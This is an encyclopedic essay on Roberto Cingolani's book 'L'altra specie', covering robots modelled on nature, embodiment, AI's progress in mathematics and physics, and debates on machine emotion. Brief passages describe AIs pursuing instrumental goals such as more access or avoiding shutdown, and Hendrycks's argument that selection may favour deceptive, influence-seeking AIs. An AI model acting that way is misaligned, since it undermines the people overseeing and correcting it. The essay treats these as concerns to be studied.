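# Roberto Cingolani's "L'altra specie" (2019): eight questions about humans and machines

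## The book, its author and its eight questions

*L'altra specie. Otto domande su noi e loro* is a short Italian book about robots and artificial intelligence by the physicist Roberto Cingolani. Il Mulino, a publishing house in Bologna, published it in 2019 as a 168-page paperback in its series Intersezioni. The publisher's English catalogue lists it as *The Other Species: Eight Questions about Us and Them*. "Them" refers to robots and AI, which Cingolani groups together as a second, manufactured species living beside humans. When he wrote the book, he was scientific director of the Italian Institute of Technology (IIT) in Genoa, a publicly funded research centre whose laboratories build robots.

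The book seems aimed at curious general readers rather than engineers, though its publisher, Il Mulino, does not name an intended reader. After the prologue and introduction, each question gets at most about twenty pages. In its summary, the publisher borrows from *Blade Runner*, the 1982 film about artificial people who are hard to tell from real ones, to describe the book's humanoids.

### The eight questions

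The introduction has the title "Gli alieni sono già qui", the aliens are already here. Eight chapters follow, and each has a question for its heading:

1. Who is the other species?
2. How do you create another species?
3. What is there beyond the humanoid?
4. How far can we imitate nature?
5. Emotions (and stupidity): will "they" have them too?
6. An ethically responsible species?
7. What should we be afraid of?
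8. What frontiers lie beyond this new species?

Half the chapters cover what the machines are and how people make them, before the book turns to emotions. That fits the end of the publisher's summary, which describes the great challenge as understanding billions of years of evolution and then imitating it. The book doesn't reach ethics and fear until chapters six and seven.

"Species" is a metaphor here. Biologists commonly use the word for a population whose members breed with one another and share a line of descent. Robots do neither, since people design them and factories build them. Il Mulino puts "other" in quotation marks in the summary, and Cingolani does the same with "loro" (they) in his fifth heading, so both keep some distance from the idea.

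The sixth heading could be about whether machines can bear responsibility for what they do, or about whether they will behave well. The summary replaces this with an easier question, about what ethical problems such machines will raise. A self-driving car, for example, raises problems for engineers, insurers and legislators even if nobody thinks the car can be to blame. The parenthesis in the fifth heading is probably a joke with a serious point, that engineers who copied the human mind faithfully might get its stupidity along with its feelings.

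Two large subjects, work and consciousness, have no heading of their own. The summary opens with machines replacing people in the workplace, so Cingolani presumably discusses work in another chapter. Consciousness means having subjective experience, as distinct from behaving intelligently, and the closest the summary comes to it is the question of whether members of the other species can feel emotions. A robot can back away from a ledge and widen its camera eyes in a show of fear without experiencing anything. The fifth chapter can leave consciousness out if having an emotion only means showing it, or being guided by an internal signal that does the job of fear, but if it means feeling the emotion, the difficulty is whether a machine can be conscious.

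### From nanotechnology to Leonardo

Cingolani came to robots from physics. He was born in Milan in 1961 and grew up in Bari, where he took his degree and a doctorate. He took a second doctorate at the Scuola Normale Superiore in Pisa. From 1988 to 1991 he worked at the Max Planck Institute in Stuttgart under the Nobel laureate Klaus von Klitzing. He then moved to the university in Lecce, where he founded and directed a national laboratory for nanotechnology, the engineering of materials and devices at a scale of billionths of a metre. In 2005 he moved to IIT, where he stayed for fourteen years while its groups built humanoid, four-legged and plant-like robots.

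He left in 2019, the year the book came out, to become chief technology and innovation officer at Leonardo, Italy's partly state-owned aerospace and defence company, where he led work on cybersecurity and AI. In February 2021 the prime minister, Mario Draghi, made him minister for ecological transition, a new post that combined environmental and energy policy. Climate campaigners objected to his calls for a slower transition and his support for natural gas. The government fell in 2022, and in May 2023 Cingolani returned to Leonardo as chief executive.

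He no longer holds that post. Kington (2026) reported in *Outgoing Leonardo boss touts ‘Michelangelo Dome,’ cyber tack as key achievements* that the Italian government decided in April 2026 not to give him a second three-year term and chose Lorenzo Mariani, who had effectively been his deputy. The decision surprised people in the industry, since under Cingolani the company had added 20,000 staff and its share price had risen from 10 to 64 euros. Some experts thought he had lost support because his "bullets and bytes" strategy emphasized digital security, while the government wanted large quantities of munitions and hardware. By the end of July, Mariani was speaking as chief executive. According to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Leonardo*, he called the industrial plan he had inherited realistic and solid, and expected to revise it around the turn of the year.

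Cingolani's next role is less clear. In June, Santoni (2026) reported in *Cingolani avvistato a Palazzo Chigi. Una nuova poltrona per lui* that Cingolani had been offered a post at a nuclear agency. In September, HuffPost Italia still introduced him by his former jobs.

Cingolani made a remark at his farewell press conference that bears on the book's later chapters. Kington reports that he said a defence company should never be wholly independent of the state, because a firm that pursued only profit might sell to an enemy country. He was talking about weapons makers, not AI, but the danger he saw was in the people who own and sell a technology. The same thought appears in his September interview with Ucciero, in *Roberto Cingolani*. The headline attributes to him the view that AI has neither the instinct nor the ambition to dominate the world, and that the problem is who uses it.

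That view comes from the interview, not the book. The eight questions and the idea of a second species that people make by imitating nature come from the book. Cingolani's answers on jobs, responsibility and control come from interviews, including one from 2024, when he was running an arms company and AI had changed since he wrote the book.

### AI in 2019 and the generative AI that followed

Nearly everything listed in the publisher's summary has a body. The list includes humanoids (robots modeled on humans), four-legged "animaloids" (modeled on animals), robot insects, and "plantoids" (robots modeled on plants, with intelligent roots). Algorithms, which are step-by-step procedures that a computer can carry out, come near the end. AI comes last, applied to large stores of data and controlling hundreds of robots. This emphasis on bodies fits what researchers call embodiment, the view that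 intelligence depends on having a body that acts in the world. On that view, a machine learns what "heavy" means by lifting things, and a program that has only processed the word doesn't fully understand it.

Most AI systems of the time were specialised for one task. The main method was machine learning, in which engineers collect examples of a task instead of writing out its rules, and an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers inside a mathematical function until the function's outputs fit the examples. By 2019 engineers had used neural networks, which are functions built from many simple connected units, to recognise faces, transcribe speech, translate between languages and beat champions at the board game Go. A network that played Go could not describe a photograph, and a new task usually required new data and more training.

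A lecture programme from two years before the book gives some idea of how AI looked to an educated Italian public. In autumn 2017, Politecnico di Torino's *Costruire il futuro* (2017) offered talks by Cingolani on new technological developments and by the science broadcaster Piero Angela on the technological society. The session on artificial intelligence used the example of Watson, the IBM system that won the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011 by searching a large store of documents for candidate answers and scoring the evidence for each.

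Generative AI, which learns from large amounts of data to produce text, images, code or other content, already existed in 2019, but few people outside the field had used it. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages that year. GPT-2 could continue a paragraph in plausible English, but its text tended to become less coherent as it went on.

A language model is a system that engineers train to predict text. The text goes in as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for each position the model gives every possible next token a probability. Multiplied together, these give the probability of a whole passage:

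P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Here w₁ is the first token, and the bar means "given". Training uses an enormous body of text to adjust the model's internal numbers so that the tokens people wrote become more probable. To produce text, a program repeatedly runs the model, picks a token according to its probabilities and adds it to the passage.

That training method doesn't target any particular task, but text contains translations, proofs, recipes, arguments and computer programs, and a model that predicts all of them well has to learn much of what it takes to produce them. Developers found that larger models trained on more data did this better, and they added further training on human judgments of good and bad answers. OpenAI released ChatGPT, which was built this way, to the general public in November 2022.

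Agents came next. These are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps, using tools, with little human direction. The model's output goes to a tool such as a web browser or a code interpreter, the result comes back as more text, and the cycle repeats until the task is done or something stops it. Long tasks also raise the issue of instrumental goals, which a system pursues because they help it achieve another goal. More money, more access or more time before being switched off may help a system with almost any task. Pursuing these requires no instinct or human ambition, so the denial in Cingolani's September headline does not by itself rule out the concern.

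Software without a body has since acquired the broad range of skills that robots lacked. Those skills came from what humans had written, whereas the publisher's summary describes engineers imitating what evolution made. This does not refute embodiment, and roboticists have since begun to put this kind of software into robots. But the population Cingolani described in 2019 now includes a very large group that barely appears in his publisher's list.

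### Reception and a television episode

The book seems to have drawn little notice in print. Reviews are hard to find, and Il Mulino quotes none on its page. The lack of reviews is only weak evidence that few people read it, since a short book by a well-known scientist can sell in shops and at public talks without being discussed much online. It is also unclear how often scholars cited it. The English title comes from the publisher's catalogue, which leaves the chapter headings in Italian, and is not evidence of an English edition.

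Two years before *L'altra specie*, Il Mulino had published another book on a related subject, *I robot e noi* (Robots and Us, 2017). Its author, Maria Chiara Carrozza, was a bioengineer at the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna in Pisa who worked on artificial hands and wearable robots, and she had been minister of education in 2013 and 2014. Both books were written for general readers by leaders of Italian robotics research, and Cingolani later became a minister too. Carrozza's title pairs "us" with robots, a kind of machine. Cingolani's subtitle pairs "us" with "them", as one might speak of another people, and his idea of a species takes that comparison further.

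The idea also reached a wider audience through Angela, for decades the best-known presenter of science on Italian television. His series *Prepararsi al futuro* included an episode subtitled "toward a new species?" (in English translation). According to the entry for *Artificial intelligence and natural intelligence*, Cingolani was the guest and repeatedly argued that a technology's benefits must outweigh its drawbacks, including economic and environmental ones that are easy to miss. The subtitle is close to the title of his book, which was then recent, but the entry doesn't mention the book.

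The episode probably dates from 2020, though some accounts give 2022. A companion entry, *Preparing for the future*, lists all eight episodes as released on 21 December 2020 on RaiPlay, the streaming service of the public broadcaster RAI. Both entries come from film databases and not from RAI, so they need support. VelvetMag's *Giovanni Parapini racconta Young Stories* (2021) provides some support. In this February 2021 interview, Parapini, a RAI executive, spoke of the programme with Angela as already launched. The episode entry also describes Cingolani as a researcher at Leonardo, which he was in December 2020 but not in the autumn of 2022, when he was a minister.

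The later date belongs to a second series of the same name. Rai Cultura's *Prepararsi al futuro* (2022) announced sixteen half-hour lessons for pupils in the last three years of upper secondary school, on Rai 3 every Friday afternoon from 14 October. Angela, who had died that August, conceived and wrote them. The thirteenth is on artificial intelligence. Rai Cultura did not name Cingolani in its announcement, but it listed the earlier series among the programmes the new one drew on, so the lessons may reuse parts of his conversation with Angela.

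## Robots as a species made by imitating nature

Cingolani's idea of a second species depends on his claim that engineers should learn from evolution how to build one. He explained this claim briefly in Regione Lombardia's *Domestic robots?*, an interview from the autumn of 2017. Its introduction refers to a regional research prize that the neurologist Giacomo Rizzolatti was to receive on 8 November, and VareseNews's *Giacomo Rizzolatti vince il premio “Lombardia è ricerca”* (2017) reported the jury's choice of Rizzolatti on 6 September of that year.

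Cingolani's argument starts from the solutions that living things evolved, which work well, adapt and use very little energy. One is the link between body and mind, which took millions of years to develop and which he considered most distinctive in primates and humans. He thought biochemistry governed both this link and emotion. Treating AI as pure computation therefore leaves out half of what made intelligence possible, and merely imitating human behaviour copies only the surface. Cingolani wanted engineers to work with psychologists, biochemists and materials scientists to transfer nature's solutions into technology. He called the robot that acts like a person "just the tip of the iceberg" and also had in mind replacement organs and biodegradable materials.

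According to a chapter in Ferrara and Ceppi's *Ideas and the Matter*, Cingolani's "atomic design" treats nature as the most perfect system and the only model to pursue. But the chapter also quotes the architect Frei Otto, who pointed out that the hammer, the knife and the wheel had no biological model. Some bacteria do have a rotary motor, but the people who built the first carts did not copy it. Evolution keeps whatever reproduces well enough and can only modify what already exists, so its results need not be perfect. In the human eye, for example, the nerve fibres run in front of the light receptors and leave a blind spot where they exit. An engineer starting afresh would put them behind.

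Roboticists who imitate nature must also choose what to copy. Cingolani told Umberto Torelli (2014) that IIT's robotics increasingly aimed to imitate nature and to copy the processes behind human evolution. A speaker in the University of Vermont's *How evolution shapes the way roboticists think* (2011) had complained that roboticists usually copy evolution's end products, such as springy limbs and walking gaits, and ignore selection and development. Most of IIT's robots also copy end products without using selection or development.

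### A plant, a quadruped, a child and an adult

Cingolani said in 2017 that IIT had platforms for "the entire evolutionary path", with robots modelled on a plant, a quadruped, a child and an adult. Each robot tested a different idea, but "evolutionary path" is a loose term here, since animals do not descend from plants, and children and adults are the same species.

The plant robot comes closest to copying a process. A real root adds cells just behind its tip while the older part stays still, so most of the root never rubs against the soil. The robotic root in *A Novel Growing Device Inspired by Plant Root Soil Penetration Behaviors* (Sadeghi, Tonazzini and colleagues, 2014) grows the same way, adding layers of material that push the tip forward and leave a hollow tube behind. A later root, described in *Toward Growing Robots* (Del Dottore, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2018), carries a miniature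 3D printer in its tip and bends by laying down more plastic on one side. According to IIT, each tip has touch, humidity, gravity and temperature sensors that guide its growth, and the robot has artificial leaves that respond to moisture. The European Union put 1.6 million euros into the project. CORDIS's *Plantoid robotic solutions inspired by plants* describes the prototype as a demonstration of techniques with no particular application.

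The application Cingolani had in mind was an endoscope that would explore the human body as roots explore the ground. Its appeal is that a tube that lengthens at the tip would not have to slide along tissue. Del Dottore and colleagues add that slow growth, a drawback elsewhere, could also be an advantage near delicate tissue. But a device that melts plastic would need a different material inside a patient, and even in soil the technique has not reached industry. In the European Science-Media Hub's *A scientist's opinion* (2025), the researcher Mònica Mir Llorente said robotic roots were still far from being a technology that industry could produce.

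Measurements support some of the claim about efficiency. *Biomimetic Design of Soil-Engaging Components* reports a root-inspired probe that met 13.4% less resistance in granular soil and used about 13% less energy. *Bioinspired Drilling for Extraterrestrial Applications* reports a reduction of up to 70% compared with conventional drilling, but in force rather than energy. Copying roots therefore helps, but the size of the benefit varies greatly with the device and what it is compared with.

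IIT's quadruped, HyQ, stands a metre tall and weighs about 90 kilograms. Semini and colleagues (2011) built it to study running, jumping and careful walking over rough ground, with disaster sites as one intended use. Its successor, HyQ-Blue, has position, balance and force sensors, and the University of Trento compares it to the mules of Italy's Alpine troops. The engineers imitated animals' legs and one of their reflexes, but used hydraulics instead of muscles to drive the legs. IEEE Spectrum's *HyQ Quadruped Robot Learns to Avoid Stumbles, Visits London* explains that when smoke or vegetation blocks the cameras and a foot hits something, an algorithm lifts the leg over the obstacle before the robot can lose its balance.

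The child is iCub, which a European project developed for research on embodiment. Andrade Chavez, Traversaro and Pucci (2019), in *Six-Axis Force Torque Sensor Model-Based In Situ Calibration Method*, report that it is 104 centimetres tall and has 53 independent movements. It has cameras, microphones, force sensors and a pressure-sensitive skin with some 4,000 touch points. In *Peripersonal Space and Margin of Safety around the Body*, researchers used the skin on its forearms and palms to teach it to associate the sight of a nearby object with being touched. In another experiment, *Humanoid infers Archimedes' principle*, iCub learned physical relations from accumulated experience, but its body supplied only part of the information, because the learning system received each object's shape as a ready-made 120-bit code.

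R1, the adult robot, was designed to a target of 12,000 to 16,000 euros per robot in a batch of about 2,000, according to *The design and validation of the R1 personal humanoid*, by Parmiggiani, Fiorio and colleagues, including Cingolani. The team chose plastic parts and put the robot on wheels. It has stereo cameras, a depth sensor, a face made of coloured lights, and skin on its hands and forearms, and it can carry a little under 1.5 kilograms at arm's length. Cingolani imagined it as a smartphone that could move, picking things up for a frail person or fetching medicine. In Telos A&S's *The dream man* (2016), he expected R1 to be on the market in about two years. Euronews (2016) reported that an operator was then steering it by joystick.

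### Who does the selecting

A general test that the biologist Richard Lewontin gave in 1970 can help decide whether "species" means more than a resemblance between these machines. Natural selection acts on any population whose members vary, pass on their differences, and leave more or fewer descendants because of them. The test does not require cells or genes.

Robots vary, and their designs have a kind of inheritance. R1's skin, for example, came from iCub. In Creatori di Futuro's *Io, e i robot. Intervista Daniele Pucci, fondatore di Generative Bionics*, Pucci, who worked on iCub and now runs the IIT spin-off Generative Bionics, speaks of the "genetics" of his company's robots. He expects models for different trades to share nearly 80% of one platform. Some designs are also built in greater numbers than others. IIT made 60 iCubs between 2009 and 2020, but no iCub helped to make another.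 Engineers choose the changes, and funders and customers choose which designs continue. This is closer to dog breeding than to natural selection, although engineers can also move a part from one lineage to another, which breeders cannot do.

Researchers have simulated something closer to natural selection. Del Dottore and colleagues describe Karl Sims's virtual creatures, whose bodies and controllers evolved together as the highest scorers survived and reproduced. Hod Lipson and Jordan Pollack 3D-printed designs that had evolved in simulation, but people had to assemble the parts and add the motors. In both cases, a programmer chose the scoring criteria.

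The book's last question is what lies beyond the new species. The same IIT review describes one possible frontier, a hypothetical robot that people would release in a minimal form and that would build the rest of itself from materials it found. None of the robots in the review could do this. The plant-like root still needs someone to supply its plastic. A machine that gathered its own materials and made copies of itself would be a much better candidate for a species than anything IIT built.

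AI models pass Lewontin's test more easily than robots do. Developers can copy a model exactly at almost no cost, and a model adapted from an earlier one inherits most of the earlier model's internal numbers. People make more copies and imitations of the models they find useful. Training, however, usually adjusts one model step by step rather than choosing among offspring.

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, called AI a "digital species" in a 2024 talk, but warned his audience not to take the phrase too literally. He was mostly describing software that talks with people, whereas Cingolani describes robots with roots, legs and skin. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco, made a more literal argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He argued that competing companies and armies adopt whichever AIs get results, so those AIs spread.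 Traits that help an AI spread could include deception or a tendency to gain influence, even if no buyer wants them. As people delegate more decisions to AIs, they also do less to select which AIs spread.

One objection is that breeders made dogs friendlier than wolves, and customers could likewise select for obedient AI. Hendrycks allows for this but doubts that competitors will be free enough to be choosy or will see the traits that matter. Lewontin's conditions, which car designs and popular songs arguably also meet, show that selection can act on AIs but not which traits it will favour. That depends on who chooses, what they can observe and how hard they are competing.

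### Twenty watts

The claim that nature uses little energy has a famous example. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so in a day it uses

20 W × 24 h = 480 Wh = 0.48 kWh.

Nvidia's specification for the B200, a data-centre chip for AI, allows up to 1,000 watts. At full power for a day that is

1,000 W × 24 h = 24,000 Wh = 24 kWh,

or fifty times as much, before counting the cooling and the rest of the server. Rispoli (2021), in *Intelligenza Naturale (IN) e Intelligenza Artificiale (IA)*, drew a starker contrast with the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, whose 30 megawatts would run a million and a half brains. Rispoli, a physiologist at the University of Ferrara, argued that such machines still perform below an insect's nervous system.

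But watts measure how fast something uses energy, and efficiency also depends on how much it gets done. Pugno and Saracco, in *Energia*, use the example of a craftsman who makes one chair in a ten-hour day and uses about 1 kilowatt-hour. A machine that makes a hundred chairs is the more efficient of the two if it uses less than 100. For any worker or machine,

energy per task = power × time ÷ number of tasks completed.

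A chip that draws fifty times a brain's power therefore uses less energy per task if it completes tasks more than fifty times as fast. Suppose a translator spends an hour on a page and the chip needs the equivalent of 36 seconds at full power. The brain uses 20 watt-hours and the chip 10. These times are invented, and a full account would add the energy used by the translator's body and the data centre, plus a share of the energy used in training. But the example shows why the fifty-fold gap in power isn't enough to determine which is more efficient. Rispoli's insect example has a similar problem, since an insect outperforms a computer at what insects do but can't translate anything.

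The energy efficiency of living things matters more when a machine has to carry its own battery. Parmiggiani and colleagues describe a battery for R1 that holds about 380 watt-hours. IIT announced three hours of use at the launch, which implies an average draw of about 127 watts. A person averages about 100 watts and can climb stairs, which R1 cannot.

### Skills without a body

IIT presented R1 partly as an argument for embodiment. It said that most AI research ignored the body, whereas neuroscience showed that intelligence develops to suit the body that houses it. In an earlier essay, Giorgio Metta, who led the R1 team, and his colleagues Sandini and Tagliasco disputed the belief, still common among scientists, that engineers could design a mind for a machine without a body.

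The broad skills that language models have gained from text are a serious problem for the embodied view, which implies that the body should come first. A model that has never held a glass can explain why one breaks when it falls. Such models then helped improve robots. Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna's *Robot umanoidi e sistemi adattivi nei processi industriali* (2026) credits generative AI and agents with the shift from fixed rules to learned behaviour that lets Chinese humanoids practise kung fu.

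Useful physical work has come more slowly. The American company Figure reported in November 2025 that its humanoids had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts in over 1,250 hours at a BMW plant. This is real factory work, at about 72 parts an hour, but it is one repeated task in a place arranged for it. Housework is harder. Merritt (2026), in *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*, described Neo, a soft-bodied robot from the company 1X that moves slowly, lasts four hours on a charge and still needs help with chores. Hardware prices have fallen much faster than the robots' usefulness has grown. Demaitre (2025), in *Unitree designs R1 humanoid robot to be agile and affordable*, reported a Chinese humanoid at $5,900, close to the few thousand euros IIT once hoped for with its own robot, also called R1. The Unitree robot runs for about an hour, and Rocking Robots'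 *New Unitree humanoid sells for under 6000* reported that it was unclear how much of the agility it demonstrated was autonomous.

Generative Bionics is more cautious than IIT was in 2016. Pucci presented its platform, Gene.01, in Las Vegas in January 2026, and the company has raised 70 million euros. He plans to put robots in hospitals before homes, because he expects a robot with experience of patients to be readier for a household. A welding robot for the shipbuilder Fincantieri is due to reach pre-production in four years. It must climb over beams and pipes to reach the joint, handle the torch skilfully, and produce a weld that passes certification. Pucci has so far given a design and a schedule, but no success rates.

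Unlike Cingolani, he favours the human shape because of the available data, not because it is evolution's best solution for the job. Engineers had already recorded human movements and forces, for uses such as remote surgery, and those recordings transfer more easily to a humanoid than to a robot shaped like an octopus.

Defenders of embodiment can reasonably reply that language models learned from people with bodies. A description of a heavy suitcase contains something its author learned by lifting one. The models may therefore rely on embodied knowledge rather than show that it is unnecessary. The slow progress of robot hands is also roughly what the theory predicts. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in 1988 that it was easier to give a computer adult-level performance on intelligence tests than a one-year-old's perception and mobility. He explained that evolution had spent far longer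 on perception and mobility. Pucci's company has accordingly covered its robot in a skin that measures force, and he dismisses rivals who talk only about models that connect vision, language and action. Mazzolai, at IIT, still argues in *A vision towards bioinspired sustainable robotics* (2025) for copying both the bodies and the energy-saving behaviour of living things.

A less biological explanation for the gap is that the internet holds an enormous amount of text but very little information about how hard to grip a wet plate. Generative Bionics plans to spend part of its money on a "data factory" that reproduces working situations, both physically and in simulation. If robots trained on these records become good with their hands, that would favour the data explanation, though the records would still have come from bodies. Language models have already disproved the stronger claim in Metta's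 essay, at least if "mind" there means a broad range of intellectual abilities, because a machine can acquire those without a body of its own, though it has not yet learned manual tasks such as washing dishes that way.

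## Intelligence, emotions and consciousness in machines

Cingolani's fifth question is whether "they", the machines, will have emotions and also stupidity. The publisher's summary does not mention stupidity, so it is unclear what kind the chapter discusses. In interviews, Cingolani used the word about people and said their stupidity worried him more than AI did.

Cingolani answered the question about emotions in AgenSIR's *Artificial intelligence. Cingolani (IIT), robotics is mankind’s ally*, an undated interview from his years at IIT. He said that robots decide by following an algorithm and calculating probabilities. In his view, human emotion, creativity and unpredictability are governed by a complex biochemical process that robots will never have, so no technology could give a machine human self-consciousness or emotions. He also found it hard to imagine AI exceeding human performance,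 and thought that people's "weaknesses" made them superior.

This answer combines three claims about how well machines can perform, whether they can create and whether they can feel. Evidence against one is not necessarily evidence against the others. For example, a chess program can beat every human player, but hardly anyone thinks it enjoys winning.

The biochemistry argument also has a gap, because even if biochemistry produces creativity and emotion in people, something else might produce them in a machine. Similarly, IIT's quadruped robot HyQ walks without muscles. A language model can answer the same question differently twice, so unpredictability doesn't require biochemistry. People can check a machine's performance and creativity by looking at what it produces, but they have no equally direct way to check whether it feels anything.

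### Performance

Machines had overtaken people at some tasks before Cingolani wrote the book. Donghi (2025), in *La superintelligenza artificiale*, takes the example of image recognition from a book by the computer scientist Nello Cristianini. In 2012 a program called AlexNet put 83.6% of test pictures in the right category. Two years later the researcher Andrej Karpathy sorted 1,500 of the pictures by hand and scored 94.9%, and a year after that a program reached 96.4%. Cingolani must have known of such results, so he probably meant human performance across all tasks.

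That is now hard to defend for intellectual work, including in his own subject. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from eleven areas of theoretical physics. They say a typical problem would take a world expert up to about a day, and they doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the set. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working alone with web search and code execution, got 49 right at an average cost of under three dollars each. The graders at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they checked with the experts who had supplied the problems, the mistakes turned out to be in the experts' solutions.

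The only failure was on a problem that gave a curve and asked for an equation that would produce it. Each system took the test only once, so a repeat might give a slightly different score. More importantly, the problems call for known techniques, and Chandra and colleagues say that AI agents had yet to make a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. In their experience, agents are poor at dropping a problem that proves too hard and finding an easier one that is just as interesting. The test therefore shows that machines can match or beat experts at calculation, which is only one part of a physicist's job.

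The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reported in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that Levent Alpöge had used Anthropic's models to prove a general form of the hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof runs to 17.4 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Aaronson's title makes fun of "stochastic parrots", a 2021 phrase for systems that string words together by probability. Cingolani described machines in much the same way. His description is roughly right about how a language model picks its next word, but it does not imply a low limit on what the model can produce.

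### Creativity

The philosopher Margaret Boden defined creative ideas as new, surprising and valuable. This is a useful test because it applies to the idea itself, whether a human or a machine produced it.

The best case to try it on is the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. It concerns puzzles in which a player gives each point of a network one of *k* colours. Each link has a rule that permits exactly one colour at one end for each colour at the other. Some puzzles have a colouring that satisfies at least a fraction 1 − ε of the rules, and in others no colouring satisfies more than a fraction δ. Khot conjectured that, however small ε and δ are, telling these two kinds of puzzle apart is NP-hard for some *k*. Computer scientists believe NP-hard problems have no fast solution method.

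The conjecture matters because many other results follow from it. One example concerns the problem of dividing a network's points into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. A fast method from the 1990s guarantees about 87.8% of the maximum, and the conjecture implies that guaranteeing any more is NP-hard.

OpenAI released an AI proof on 6 October 2026, as one of 372 mathematical results. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) published the first reactions of his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years. Proofs in this area usually write each colour as a long string of bits, so that a random test can detect errors by reading only a few of them. In the AI proof, Moshkovitz found "a completely new bizarre code", built by a recursive construction, instead of the familiar long code or short code. She called it "alien craziness".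 Cingolani's introduction also says that aliens are already here, but most of the aliens he means are animals or plants.

Moshkovitz admired the work but thought the paper so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help, and she still suspected that a more natural proof exists. People were also making progress. According to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026), three computer scientists hurried to publish a milestone of their own when they heard rumours of the AI result. The code is still new, and a construction that surprises a specialist and settles her field's central question easily passes Boden's test.

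Matrix multiplication is a good test of whether the models only recombine what people have written, as a sceptic might claim, because the expert opinion in their training text was often wrong. Multiplying two *n* × *n* tables of numbers by the school method takes about *n*³ steps, and researchers had spent decades lowering the exponent. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that the lowest possible value was 2. In October OpenAI's model found a method with exponent 9/4, by an approach unlike earlier ones, and in November it proved that no method can do better, whereas a system that repeated its sources would have favoured 2.

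But people chose these problems, and choosing well is creative too. Chandra and colleagues found that agents lacked a physicist's "taste": when asked to invent problems, they dwelt on details that a person might find dull. The researchers admit that they can't quantify this and that others may have had different experiences. Cingolani would still have a case if he had claimed only that machines were worse at deciding what is worth doing, but he claimed that creativity as a whole depends on biochemistry.

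### Relating what one knows

In 2024, when language models were widely familiar, Cingolani made a different argument in *I CONFINI DELL'IA*, an issue of Civiltà delle Macchine, the magazine that Leonardo's foundation publishes. The interviewer asked him whether AI could become an autonomous entity that taught itself. He imagined a brain with added chips that gave it everything on the web, including languages, scientific laws and historical data. He asked what use all that would be without the ability to relate one piece of knowledge to another, and said the decisive factor was intelligence, specifically human intelligence.

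Cingolani is right that storing information is not intelligence. But his example is a human brain with chips in it, so it can't show that a machine would be unable to make the connections.

Two results from 2026 show machines making them. The first concerns how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart, a question the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946. Erdős conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than *n*. In May an OpenAI model found a counterexample, which Quanta Magazine (2026) called innovative because it used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics. Human mathematicians substantially improved the result within weeks.

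The second comes from the physics test, where one problem is to take a published calculation about black holes in five dimensions and find the answer in four. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and the Chinese model GLM 5.3 used the five-dimensional formulas without adapting them, which is the failure Cingolani had in mind. Astra and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 got it right. Astra also solved 46 of the 50 problems with web search turned off, so it was not simply looking up the connections. Machines differ in their ability to relate knowledge, and some now have a good deal of it.

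### Emotions between partners

Whether a machine can have emotions depends partly on where emotions are thought to occur. In *Vivere con i robot* (Living with Robots), published in Italian in the same year as Cingolani's book, the philosophers Paul Dumouchel and Luisa Damiano place emotions in the interactions between people. Simonetti (2020), who reviewed the book, explains that they start from two existing approaches. External robotics gives robots the outward signs of emotion so that people attribute feelings to them. In internal robotics, researchers try to reproduce the mechanisms that generate emotions in living things, and they treat the results as genuine emotions. Cingolani's biochemistry argument is an objection to the internal approach.

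Dumouchel and Damiano propose that emotion is a way for partners to coordinate. In what they call an affective loop, each partner responds to the other and changes what the other does next. The loop can work even when one partner misreads the other. If a care robot mistakes a patient's irritation for fear and slows down, and the patient then relaxes, the two have coordinated even though the robot was wrong about the feeling. According to Bianchini and Datteri's *Lettura critica di P. Dumouchel e L. Damiano, Vivere con i robot* (2020), the book's main thesis is that people can speak authentically of robot emotions in this sense.

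On this account, a robot needs the right place in a relationship to have emotions, but no particular chemistry. Yet two partners could coordinate perfectly well even if one of them felt nothing. A theory of coordination also has to explain the fear people feel when they are alone as something carried over from life with others.

The roboticist Antonio Chella has also tried to build part of a robot's inner life. Manzotti's *Il robot emozionato* (2026) describes how Chella's group in Palermo gave the humanoid robot Pepper an inner monologue, in which it weighs options in words while it works. A model called SUSAN links the monologue to emotions, following the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio's theory that bodily signals guide decisions. In one experiment, Pepper stood before a mirror in a surgical mask and reasoned that the robot in the reflection was itself, so the mask must be on its own face.

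Manzotti, a philosopher who once wrote a manifesto on machine consciousness with Chella, admires the engineering but warns readers not to see too much in it. The robot Pepper recognised Pepper's body, and the "me" in its monologue is a pointing word like "here", which a machine can use correctly without having a self. Chella has begun to develop signals that function like emotions, so Cingolani's claim that machines will never have emotions is already doubtful, unless he meant emotions that the machine feels.

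### Does the material matter?

The neuroscientist Anil Seth, who wrote the 2026 article *The stuff matters*, is the best-known scientific defender of a view like Cingolani's. A brain keeps a body alive by constantly predicting and adjusting its heartbeat, temperature and blood chemistry. Seth thinks emotions are how this regulation feels from within, so fear, for example, is partly the brain's perception of a pounding heart. A language model has no body to regulate in this way.

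Seth also doubts that a brain has a program that engineers could copy. Software can move unchanged from one computer to another, but each signal in a neuron alters the cell's chemistry and structure, which then alter later signals, so what the tissue does can't be clearly separated from what it is. A simulation of a process also need not reproduce it. The philosopher John Searle pointed out in 1980 that a computer model of a rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet.

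Functionalists answer that a mental state is defined by its causes, its effects and its interactions with other states, so any material with the right organisation could have one. They can accept that simulated rain makes nothing wet, because some other simulations do reproduce the real thing. A simulated pocket calculator, for example, really adds. The dispute is over whether simulating a feeling would likewise produce a real one.

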